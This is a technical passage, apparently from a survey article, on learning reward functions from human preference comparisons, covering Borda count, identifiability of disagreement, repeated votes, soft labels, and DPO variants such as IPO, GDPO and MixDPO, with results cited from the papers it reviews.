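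*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that the Bradley-Terry fit can also be wrong, even with unlimited data, when some evaluators pay closer attention to comparisons than others. When choices carry little information, the fit depends as much on which comparisons people see as on their values.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They grouped respondents by political leaning and used how often each group's members picked an option to estimate how much the group valued it. They then calculated Borda counts with all options equally common and searched for the smallest change in sampling that would alter the ranking.

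Such a change existed for 306 questions, or 20%, and in 136 of them it could replace the top option. For half of the 306, it was enough to move less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others (a total variation distance below 0.23). Shirali and colleagues call this shift modest, but with four options at 25% each, it could mean almost never sampling one of them. A random shift of the same size would also have less effect than the one their search found. Still, a language model may not produce different kinds of answer anywhere near equally often.

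For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each political group's second or third choice. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. Shifting the sampling by 0.2 changed Borda count's top option.

On most questions, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, possibly because the groups often answered alike. The method may understate disagreement, since it assumes everyone with the same political leaning has the same preferences. Respondents also picked one option from a list, so the pairwise vote shares are estimates. The test shows that the problem can arise with real opinions, but not how often it affects language model training.

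### Why annotators can gain from misreporting

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about comparisons that don't involve their favourite. In the eleven-answer example, the 80% who prefer the standard answer honestly rank the grant answer second, and the grant answer wins by 0.92 to 0.80. If they all claimed to like the grant answer least, ranking it below nine answers they actually like less, its Borda count would fall to 0.20 and the standard answer would win. The standard answer would still win if only slightly more than one in six of them did this.

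Annotators rarely see every answer to a prompt, so they would have to follow a general rule, such as always voting against answers that mention grants. A reward model could learn this pattern and apply it to new answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors who understand the voting rule can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply. In the sampling example, someone could make a beat b by submitting more comparisons with c, without casting any false votes.

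Switching to another method does not necessarily remove the incentive to misreport preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under one method that accounts for differences between annotators' reward functions, a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The annotator does this by overstating how much they care about a feature that matters to nobody, including them.

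They also proved that if a method never gives any of its k annotators a reason to lie, then in the worst case its policy can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. With 40 annotators, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a voting rule that gives no voter a reason to lie must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

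Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each annotator's reward function separately and takes the median, so no single person can move the result very far. Under further assumptions, annotators have only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons. The method requires developers to know who made each comparison, which anonymous data does not record.

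These results concern what annotators could gain by misreporting, and none shows that annotators actually do it. A contractor who judges a few hundred unrelated answers probably has little reason to try. The risk seems greater when the feedback comes from a chatbot's own users, who care about its future answers and can coordinate their votes.

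## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about disagreement

A better training method could recover some of what a single reward function misses, but only if the data contain it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine it. Anonymous comparisons identify only the vote share for each pair of answers. They don't reveal whether people would disagree again tomorrow, how many had no preference, or which answer has the higher average utility. Finding these out requires other kinds of data or extra assumptions.

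### One number per pair

In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the vote share p is the average of each person's own probability of choosing answer a over answer b. If every vote comes from a different, randomly chosen person, each vote has probability p of favoring a. A million votes would give a very precise estimate of p, but no other information about the individual probabilities.

Even p takes many votes to measure precisely. With m votes, the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. MultiPref has four votes per pair, which gives a standard error of 23 percentage points when p = 0.7. At the same p, 100 votes reduce the standard error to just under 5 points, and getting the 95% margin of error down to 5 points takes about 320 votes on a single pair.

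Pukdee and colleagues show that comparison data encode these shares however the comparisons came about, even if nobody voted. Suppose a developer takes every winning answer from a strong model and every losing answer from a weak one, as with the OLMo 3 pairs. The "vote share" for a over b is then how often the strong model wrote a when the two models produced this pair. A Bradley-Terry model can fit such shares exactly, with each answer's reward equal to the log of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. A share of 0.7 in such data reflects overlap between the two models' outputs, not disagreement between people.

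### What a 50/50 vote can mean

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what a vote share leaves open. They score a preference for a as +1, a preference for b as −1, and the lack of a strict preference as 0, which covers ties, refusals to choose and answers that a person finds impossible to compare. If a researcher could ask one person about the same pair many times, that person's scores would have an average, m, between −1 and 1. The paper describes a population with three quantities:

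- Net preference, μ, is the average of m over everyone.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if half the people always choose a and the other half always choose b.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is the average probability of a 0.

When people have to choose, the model assumes that those with no strict preference flip a fair coin. The vote share is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends only on μ. An even vote means that μ is 0, but it fits all of these populations equally well:

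| Population | τ | α | Two different people disagree | One person changes their choice when asked again | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose a, half always choose b | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer cannot determine from anonymous votes alone whether to average out noise, personalise the model or ask for more information. If two populations produce the same vote shares, any test that uses the votes to tell them apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many votes it uses.

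Mixtures are possible too. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a vote share is compatible with every combination of τ and α that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

At a vote share of 0.7, μ is 0.4, so α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and τ could reach 0.84 if α is 0. At a vote share of 0.9, α is at most 0.2 and τ at most 0.36. A lopsided vote therefore limits how much lasting disagreement there can be, but only a unanimous vote rules it out.

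It is generous to assume that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 20% of people firmly prefer a, 20% firmly prefer b, and the other 60% have no preference but pick a five times out of six because it is longer. The vote share for a is then 0.7, even though the net preference is zero. If developers don't know how indifferent people choose, they can't even identify μ from anonymous votes.

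### Asking the same person twice

Having people judge the same pair twice makes it possible to calculate τ. Score each vote as +1 or −1 and multiply two votes together, so that the product is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. For two different people, the product averages μ². For one person who votes twice, it averages m², and the average of m² over the population is μ² + τ. In terms of disagreement, this means that

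chance that two different people disagree = (1 − μ²)/2

chance that one person changes their choice = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

τ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person changes their own choice. For example, at a vote share of 0.7, two different people disagree 42% of the time. If people change their own choice 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44, a little over half of its maximum at this vote share.

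This calculation assumes that a person's second vote doesn't depend on their first, but people may remember what they chose and want to be consistent. Suppose everyone would choose each option half the time if they didn't remember their first vote, but half of them remember it and repeat it. Only 25% of repeated votes then differ from the original, and τ comes out as 0.5 when it should be 0. A longer wait between votes reduces the effect of memory but also gives people time to change their minds.

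Small samples also bias the simplest estimate of τ, which is too low on average by (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of anonymous votes on the pair. For an evenly split pair with four votes, the bias is 0.25. Saravanan and colleagues provide a correction, but a corrected estimate from four votes is still very noisy.

The subtraction also works for averages over many pairs. A developer could collect three votes on each of several thousand pairs, two from one person and one from somebody else. This would give a good estimate of the average τ, though not a reliable τ for any single pair, and so show whether there is much lasting disagreement for a distributional model to capture.

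τ rises when people hold different values and also when they consistently read the instructions differently, so a high τ does not show why they differ.

### Letting people abstain

A "no preference" option separates people who waver from people who don't care, which repeating a comparison can't do because both groups change their choice half the time. The share of people who take the option is α, and the share who choose a minus the share who choose b is μ. But the option can't separate a wavering population from a divided one, so identifying μ, τ and α together requires both repeated comparisons and a "no preference" option.

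People differ in how readily they abstain. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares ways of collecting aesthetic judgements, annotators called ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the paper takes as a sign that too many ties can hide real differences in quality. A measured α therefore depends partly on how strong a preference each person needs before choosing an answer. It also doesn't show whether someone abstained because they found the answers equally good or because they couldn't compare them.

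Saravanan and colleagues tested their approach only on synthetic data. They simulated three kinds of population, which called for averaging, personalising or asking for more information, and gave them all the same vote shares. Each pair had 512 anonymous votes, 2 to 64 repeated comparisons, and the same number of votes with abstention allowed as repeated comparisons. A rule that used only the anonymous votes chose the right approach about as often as chance. Repeated comparisons showed which populations had lasting disagreement, and abstentions showed which had no preference. Only a rule that used both reliably identified all three.

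The simulated votes came from the model that the proofs assume, so these tests check the mathematics, not whether real people vote that way. They also used over a hundred times as many votes per pair as MultiPref contains. The paper's formal guarantee requires even more votes. With the simulation's settings, about 9,000 people would have to vote twice on a single pair to give 95% certainty about it, although guarantees of this kind usually require many more votes than are needed in practice.

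### Why votes do not reveal average utility

Even if a developer knows μ, τ and α, they may not know which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two small populations in which everyone values answer a at 0 and always chooses the answer they value more. In the first population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is 1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so its average utility is −1. Votes split 50/50 in both populations. Any method that learns only from the votes must rank the answers the same way for both, so it gets one of them wrong. Asking people again or letting them abstain doesn't help either, since everyone would repeat their choice and nobody would abstain.

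How consistently a person chooses between two answers carries some information about how strongly they prefer one, but a single anonymous vote from each person is not enough to recover it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose answer b's utility is 1 higher than answer a's for 70% of people and 10 lower for the other 30%. Answer b wins 51.2% of votes, although its average utility is 2.3 lower than a's. It would still win 51.2% if its utility were 1,000 lower for the minority, or if it were 0.047 higher for everyone, in which case b would be the better answer on average.

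Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the difference in utility. In one proof, they multiply everyone's utilities by some factor, say 10, and add indifferent people until the original group makes up only a tenth of the total. Every answer's average utility stays the same, but the votes move towards an even split. For example, if everyone originally valued a at 1 more than b, the vote share for a falls from 0.73 to 0.55. With a factor of 100 it falls to 0.505, and it takes nearly 40,000 votes to distinguish this from an even split. The factor has no upper limit, so no fixed number of votes guarantees a better-than-chance guess at the ranking by average utility.

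They also prove a limit on measuring how much the reward gap between two answers varies from person to person. The result covers methods that minimise an average loss over separate data points, as nearly all neural network training does. With anonymous data, no such method can reliably estimate the variance of this gap, even with unlimited votes.

Repeated votes from the same person make it possible to estimate approximately how much rewards vary between people. Two votes per person are enough to show how much people's choice probabilities vary, and dividing this variance by the square of the sigmoid's slope at the average reward gap converts it into a variance of rewards. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct DPO. The approximation works best when people's gaps are similar. It is poor for strong preferences because the sigmoid is nearly flat there, so someone with a gap of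 5 and someone with a gap of 10 both choose the same answer over 99% of the time.

An assumption about how tastes vary can replace some of the missing data. Aouad and colleagues prove that the majority's choice has the higher average utility if tastes are symmetric around the average. Symmetry means that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If two answers have equal averages, symmetry makes the vote even, and raising one answer's average can only increase its share. Their method fits a reward function to predict as many individual votes as possible, instead of minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations with personas based on real people, it ranked pairs differently from average utility 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard RLHF.

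The method reduced errors in simulations that did not build in symmetry, but the symmetry assumption fails badly in the Pell Grant example, where most students lose a little and a few gain a lot. The assumption is least safe in lopsided cases like this, which are also where a developer most needs it, because average utility and majority opinion are most likely to conflict there.

Another option is to ask people for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward function fitted to numerical utilities by least squares converges to the average utility of each answer. This works if people's ratings measure utility on a common scale, which they may not. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Someone who mostly gives 1s and 5s has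 more influence on the average than someone who stays close to 3, even if both care equally.

### Choosing among three answers

Asking people to compare three answers instead of two can reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) models each person's reward for an answer as a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, with weights that vary from person to person. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, every pair of answers splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

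Offering a third option can reveal a split that pairwise votes don't show. Suppose half the people value a long summary 3 points above a medium one and a medium one 3 points above a short one, while the other half have the opposite preferences. The Bradley-Terry model extends to three answers by making the chance of choosing each one proportional to exp(r), where r is the value the person gives it. People who like long summaries then choose long 95% of the time, medium 4.7% and short 0.2%. Over the whole population, long and short each get 47.6% of the choices and medium gets 4.7%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. Pairwise votes would be tied in both cases.

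Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. With unlimited people who each choose their favourite of three or more answers just once, the whole distribution of weights is identifiable. A full ranking isn't necessary, and nor is any record of who made which choice. The theorem does, however, rest on several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and people choose according to the extended Bradley-Terry model.
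- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (the averages of the weights' powers) to determine its shape. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of each answer vary continuously in every direction around zero. The data must therefore include answers that differ in many combinations of features, such as long but irrelevant or short but well written.
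- People's weights are independent of the prompts and answers they see.

Independence is plausible when a developer assigns prompts to contractors at random. It is less plausible in a dataset like PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts, because a person's interests may influence both what they ask and which answers they prefer. The assumption about features is also hard to check, since nobody has a complete list of what people care about in an answer.

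The theorem also identifies only the weights that people have when they choose. If everyone wanted a long summary on half of all days and a short one on the others, the three-way choices would be the same as those of a population permanently divided between the two. A developer who wants to know whether personalisation would help has to ask the same people again.

The rankings used to train InstructGPT already contain choices of this kind, but OpenAI's loss function treated them as collections of pairs and so did not use the extra information about how preferences for different answers are related.

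Chidambaram and colleagues compared two-way and three-way choices by simulating users with three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once from a set of short phrases. The researchers then tested whether an algorithm that sorts users into groups and trains a policy for each group could recover the types. For the opposite types, its accuracy was 58% for both with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. For the remaining type, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63% compared with 65%. Models trained with the correct types reached between 71% and 77%.

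The improvement is modest and far short of what the correct labels allow. Some of it may come from the extra information in each three-way choice. Identifiability means only that unlimited data would be enough, so a practical algorithm may still fail with the data available.

Pairs can also identify a person's weights if that person compares enough varied ones. Each pair gives one equation linking the weights to the probability of a choice, so the person must compare at least as many pairs as there are features. This is feasible for three or four interpretable features. A reward model usually works with thousands of features inside a neural network, so without further assumptions it would need thousands of comparisons from each person.

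### How many repeats it takes to recover average utility

Ranking answers by average utility requires less than a full description of everyone's preferences. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each person must repeat a comparison. They rank language models, but the same mathematics applies to a pair of answers. In their set-up, each of many people compares two models on one task d times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same known choice sharpness, κ. The smallest difference in average utility between any two models is Δ.

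An obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap from how often they chose each model, then average the estimates. The gap can't be larger than 1, so the method caps estimates at 1. If someone's true gap is 1, their estimate will sometimes fall below 1 by chance but never above it. Their estimate is therefore too low on average, by an amount proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of repeats per person. Adding more people doesn't remove this bias, because it affects each person's estimate in the same direction. Getting the bias below Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per person.

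Better methods avoid the bias by rewriting the gap as a series. If q is the probability that a person chooses a, their utility gap is

(1/κ) · log(q/(1 − q)) = (1/κ) · [(q − (1 − q)) + (q² − (1 − q)²)/2 + (q³ − (1 − q)³)/3 + …]

Here q² is the chance that a wins twice in a row, q³ the chance that it wins three times, and so on. With d repeats, a developer can estimate the first d terms without bias. One vote per person provides only the first term, whose average is the net preference, μ, divided by κ.

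Because the remaining terms shrink quickly, the number of repeats the better methods need grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ). With κ = 1, these terms add up to at most 0.022 after ten repeats and 0.0005 after 20. The obvious method needs a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples its requirement but adds only a fixed number of repeats for the better methods. At Δ = 0.01, 1/Δ² is 10,000 and log(1/Δ) is 4.6, though the actual requirements also depend on constant factors.

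Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. The result of d repeats depends only on the averages of q, q² and so on up to q to the power d. They construct two populations that match on all of these averages but rank the models in opposite orders. A randomised method can still reduce the average workload by stopping after a random number of repeats and giving more weight to later terms to compensate for stopping early. Some people still must make about log(1/Δ) comparisons, but the average number per person stays constant however small Δ is. In simulations, this average was between 1 and 2.24.

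These methods need fewer repeated comparisons per person, but the number of participants still has to grow with 1/Δ², because a small difference in averages is hard to detect when individual gaps vary.

Repeated comparisons also reveal the strength of people's preferences only if people are somewhat inconsistent. If κ is large, nearly everyone repeats their own choice every time, and it takes many more repeats to learn how strong their preferences are. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, where people always choose what they value more, no number of repeats is enough. The assumption that everyone has the same κ matters just as much. Someone with a utility gap of 3 and κ = 1 has the same choice probabilities as someone with a gap of 1 and κ = 3, so repeats can't distinguish a person who cares a lot from one who chooses more reliably.

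Few existing datasets have nearly enough repeats. Aiyer and Shao point to LM Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Independent repeats are easier to collect when people compare models than when they compare fixed answers, because a model can write a new answer each time. A person who sees the same two answers ten times will probably remember what they chose.

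### What each kind of data identifies

This table assumes unlimited data of each kind.

| Data | What it identifies | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous comparison per person | Vote share for each pair | Voters are a random sample | Lasting disagreement, indifference and average utility |
| The same, with symmetric tastes | Also which answer has the higher average utility | Tastes vary equally in both directions | The size of the difference in average utility |
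| Anonymous votes plus repeats by the same person | Net preference (μ) and persistent disagreement (τ) | Repeats are independent, and indifferent people choose evenly | Whether people waver or don't care |
| Votes with abstention allowed | Net preference (μ) and share with no strict preference (α) | People abstain when they have no preference | Whether people waver or are divided |
| Repeats and abstention | μ, τ and α | Both sets of assumptions above | Strength of preference and reasons for abstaining |
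| One choice among three answers per person | Distribution of reward weights | Linear rewards, varied answers and weights independent of what people see | Whether each person's weights last |
| Many varied pairs per person | Each person's reward weights | Linear rewards and at least as many pairs as features | Preferences that depend on other features |
| About log(1/Δ) repeats per person and task | Ranking by average utility | Bradley-Terry choices with a known κ that everyone shares | Differences between people in κ |
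| Numerical ratings | Average utility of each answer | Everyone uses the scale in the same way | Whether they do |

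## Training on vote shares and strength of preference

Even anonymous comparisons contain vote shares, and a developer can train on these without giving up a single reward function.

### Where a 7-to-3 vote leads

Suppose ten people compare two answers and seven of them choose a. If g is the reward gap in favour of a, the loss with the vote share as a soft label is

loss = −0.7 log sigmoid(g) − 0.3 log sigmoid(−g)

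The negative slope of this loss with respect to the gap g is 0.7 − sigmoid(g), and training widens the gap while this value is positive. The value is 0.2 when the gap is zero and falls to zero at g = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Beyond that point, training narrows the gap. If the developer records only that *a* won the vote, the value is 1 − sigmoid(g), which never reaches zero, so the loss always favours a wider gap.

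The problem comes from using the majority verdict, not from asking people for binary answers. Suppose the developer keeps all ten votes and trains the model on a randomly drawn one each time the pair comes up. The push is 1 − sigmoid(g) seven times in ten and −sigmoid(g) three times in ten, which averages 0.7 − sigmoid(g), the same as with the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of options. The only difference is that drawing single votes adds noise to each step.

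They also tested it on 10,000 photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. On held-out photographs, the average loss against people's votes was 0.510 after training on vote shares, 0.505 with a new random vote for each photograph in each pass through the data, and 0.728 with majority labels. The loss rose the longer each random vote stayed fixed, reaching 0.546 with five passes and 0.669 with 50, presumably because the network could memorise the votes.

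A dataset with one label per pair can therefore still teach a model about vote shares, provided that training stops before the model memorises individual labels. It may even be a good use of a labelling budget. *Judging with Confidence* compared language models trained to predict vote shares on 50,000 pairs with one vote each and on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. With the better of two scoring rules, the single votes gave a mean squared error of 0.076, against 0.097 for the ten-vote labels. However, the training method also differed between the two datasets, and with the other scoring rule the advantage nearly disappeared on one model and reversed on another.

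*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels in three classification tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and recognising ambiguous photographs. Vote shares reduced the KL divergence from people's votes by 13% on the sentence task, 16% on politeness and 32% on photographs. (The abstract gives 32% as the average, but these three figures average 20%.) Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and did not change significantly on the others. The researchers did not test single votes, so the results only show how vote shares compare with majority labels. None of the tasks involved training a language model to write answers.

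Soft labels did less to teach the models where people disagree. On the sentence task, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low even though 100 people had judged each item. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with reward models trained on every individual vote.

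### When preferences look certain

DPO suffers more than RLHF from labels that make a preference look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the problem to the KL penalty. DPO's reward gap is β · h, where

h = log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))

With a vote share of 0.7, the loss is lowest when h = 0.85/β, so the developer can still use β to choose how far the policy moves. If every recorded vote favours a, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is infinite, and the policy then never gives b for any β.

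This can happen even when people aren't unanimous. If 80% of the population prefers a, three randomly chosen people will all pick it about half the time, and a single vote always looks unanimous. In RLHF, a separate reward model usually offers some protection because developers regularise it, which keeps the gap finite. The KL penalty can then still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

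Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with a probability. The policy maximises its answers' average chance of beating an answer drawn from a fixed distribution, minus β times the KL divergence. Since no answer can win more than 100% of the time, the penalty always keeps some hold. The loss for one recorded choice of a is

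loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

so the target for h is finite even if nobody ever chooses b. With two equally likely answers at the start and a unanimous preference for a, the best policy gives a 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. For a 7-to-3 vote, the individual targets average 0.2/β, and the policy gives a 55% and 88% of the time, compared with 70% and 99.98% under DPO.

This average chance of winning is a Borda count, so IPO prevents runaway certainty but keeps Borda count's weaknesses.

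The paper's experiments are very small. In one, the policy chose among three answers, and the data contained one comparison of each pair. DPO put all its probability on the winner at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when β was large. Language models have billions of parameters and train for a limited time, so they may stop well short of putting all their probability on one answer.

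### Soft labels in DPO

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways of putting vote shares into DPO. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, uses the soft-label loss from the start of this section with β · h as the gap. The paper's own method, GDPO, keeps the hard-label loss but multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the vote share for the more popular answer:

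loss = −log sigmoid((2p − 1) · β · h)

For a 7-to-3 vote, 2p − 1 is 0.4. The two losses start with the same push and then diverge:

| Loss | Push at a gap of 0 | Push at a gap of 0.85 | Where the push ends | Effect of an even vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the majority as a hard label | 0.50 | 0.30 | Never | Widens the gap towards whichever answer has the label |
| cDPO | 0.20 | 0 | At 0.85 | Pulls the gap to zero |
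| GDPO | 0.20 | 0.17 | Never | None |

GDPO uses the vote share to weight each pair, while cDPO trains the model to predict the vote share itself, so only cDPO fits a model of the population's votes.

GDPO nevertheless produced answers that won more often than those of DPO or cDPO. The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on several datasets, including one of plans for everyday activities such as going to the cinema. GDPO's plans beat GPT-4's 72% of the time, compared with 66% for DPO and only 36% for cDPO. The differences were smaller on a dataset of helpful conversations, where GDPO's answers beat those of a larger PaLM 2 model 89% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO and 83% for cDPO. Yet cDPO was the best of the three, on average, at predicting which of two plans the labelling model preferred.

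The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing answers. The tests always took the policy's most likely next word, so it didn't matter how well the policy represented less popular answers. A policy that stops at the vote share also moves less from its starting point, and its most likely answer may still be mediocre.

The win rate favours sharpening because an answer counts as a full win even if the judge gives it only a 51% chance of being preferred, and a policy gains nothing from reflecting the other 49%. The larger PaLM 2 model also produced both the soft labels and the final judgments. These results give reason to doubt that better vote-share predictions automatically lead to better answers, but they don't test whether cDPO serves a divided population well.

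In the same experiments, IPO beat DPO on helpful conversations, with a win rate of 91% against the larger PaLM 2 model, but did worse than DPO on everyday plans, where its win rate was 56% and DPO's was 83%.

Ties need a decision of their own. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each answer, so two votes for a, one for b and one tie become a soft label of 0.625. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give ties their own probability by requiring the reward gap to clear a threshold, α:

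P(a beats b) = sigmoid(g − α), P(b beats a) = sigmoid(−g − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With α = 0.5 and equal rewards, each answer wins 38% of the time and people call a tie 24% of the time. Training on a tied pair pulls the gap between the two rewards to zero, whereas DPO with a hard label would push the rewards of two equally good answers apart. Such pairs are common. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found equal scores in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset scored by GPT-4.

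Guo and colleagues trained two language models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO. It also did better on data without ties, so part of the gain must come from the threshold, which requires a wider gap before a preference counts as well learned.

### Margins for contested pairs

Developers can vary such a threshold, or margin, from pair to pair. For Llama 2, Meta asked annotators how much better the chosen answer was and required a wider reward gap for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of HelpSteer3, in which annotators rate strength of preference from 1 to 3. The audit supports using these ratings to predict whether another annotator will agree, but it does not show that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step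 from 2 to 3.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, base the margin on agreement between people instead. They expected people to disagree, and reward models to do badly, when a prompt has several correct answers rather than one, or when the two answers are paraphrases that readers can't tell apart.

Their method takes n additional votes on each pair and calculates

m = |votes for a − n/2| / (n/2)

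A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an even vote gives 0, and a 7-to-3 vote gives 0.4. The reward model then trains on the original hard label, with winner w and loser l, using

loss = −log sigmoid(r(w) − r(l) − m)

Asking ten people about every pair would be expensive, so the researchers asked the language model Llama-3 70B ten times.

The margin pushes scores further apart for pairs people agree on than for contested ones, but it doesn't make the predicted probabilities match the vote shares. With one hard label per pair, the loss still keeps falling as the gap grows. Even if the hard labels came from many people who split 7 to 3, a margin of 0.4 would raise the best gap from 0.85 to 1.04, and the model would predict 74% instead of 70%. For a 9-to-1 split, it would predict 95% instead of 90%.

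The formula also does not account for which answer the additional votes favour. If the human annotator chose b and all ten model votes went to a, the margin would be 1, and training would push for an especially wide gap in favour of b. Agreement is only a rough substitute for strength of preference. In the Pell Grant example, ten representative votes would split eight to two and give a margin of 0.6, even if the eight people had only a slight preference.

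Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 examples, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers averaged their estimates. They then measured how closely the reward model's predictions correlated with this estimated population preference:

| Test examples | Number | Standard reward model | With margins |
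|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Distinguishable answers | 124 | 0.640 | 0.686 |
| Indistinguishable answers | 26 | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| Datasets used in training | 100 | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| Datasets not used in training | 50 | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The taxonomy's first distinction matters a great deal, since the standard model did much worse on prompts with several correct answers. The second distinction made almost no difference. Margins helped most on unfamiliar data, largely because of PRISM, where the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658. The correlation fell on two of the training datasets, from 0.677 to 0.637 on WebGPT and from 0.573 to 0.544 on InstructGPT-J.

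These figures are imprecise because they come from so few examples. A correlation of 0.572 from 106 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.69, and the interval for 0.377 from 50 examples is about 0.11 to 0.59. Both models were tested on the same examples, so the improvements are more certain than these intervals suggest, but the researchers report no significance test. The target is also a guess by three people about what others would choose, so it may capture widely shared expectations better than actual disagreement.

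### Strength of preference as a random variable

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) treats the strength of preference as unknown instead of using additional votes. It borrows from the mixed logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to study choices such as how people travel to work. The mixed logit model allows sensitivity to price, time and other features to vary between people, and estimates how those sensitivities are distributed.

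DPO multiplies the difference in log ratios, h, by a fixed β. MixDPO treats this multiplier as choice sharpness, κ, and draws it from a distribution:

P(w beats l) = average over κ of sigmoid(κ · h)

Here h compares w with l, and the loss is minus the logarithm of this average. Training adjusts the distribution of κ together with the policy. The researchers tried LogNormal and Gamma distributions, which took about 2% and 10% more training time than DPO, respectively.

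Averaging makes the predicted probability rise more slowly as the gap grows. If κ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, the predicted probability is 79% at h = 1 and 91% at h = 3. A single κ that also gave 79% at h = 1 would give 98% at h = 3. MixDPO therefore assigns a higher probability than a single κ would to a vote against a much higher-rated answer, and such a vote has less influence on the policy.

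Both distributions allow only positive values of κ, so everyone in the model prefers the same answer and people differ only in how reliably they choose it. If 70% of people firmly prefer a and 30% firmly prefer b, MixDPO can only represent them as a population that leans towards a. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Mixed logit models in economics can represent opposing tastes because they give each feature its own varying weight, while MixDPO has one multiplier for the whole reward.

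They trained two small open models on three datasets and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results with each model's version before preference training:

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, LogNormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
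| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
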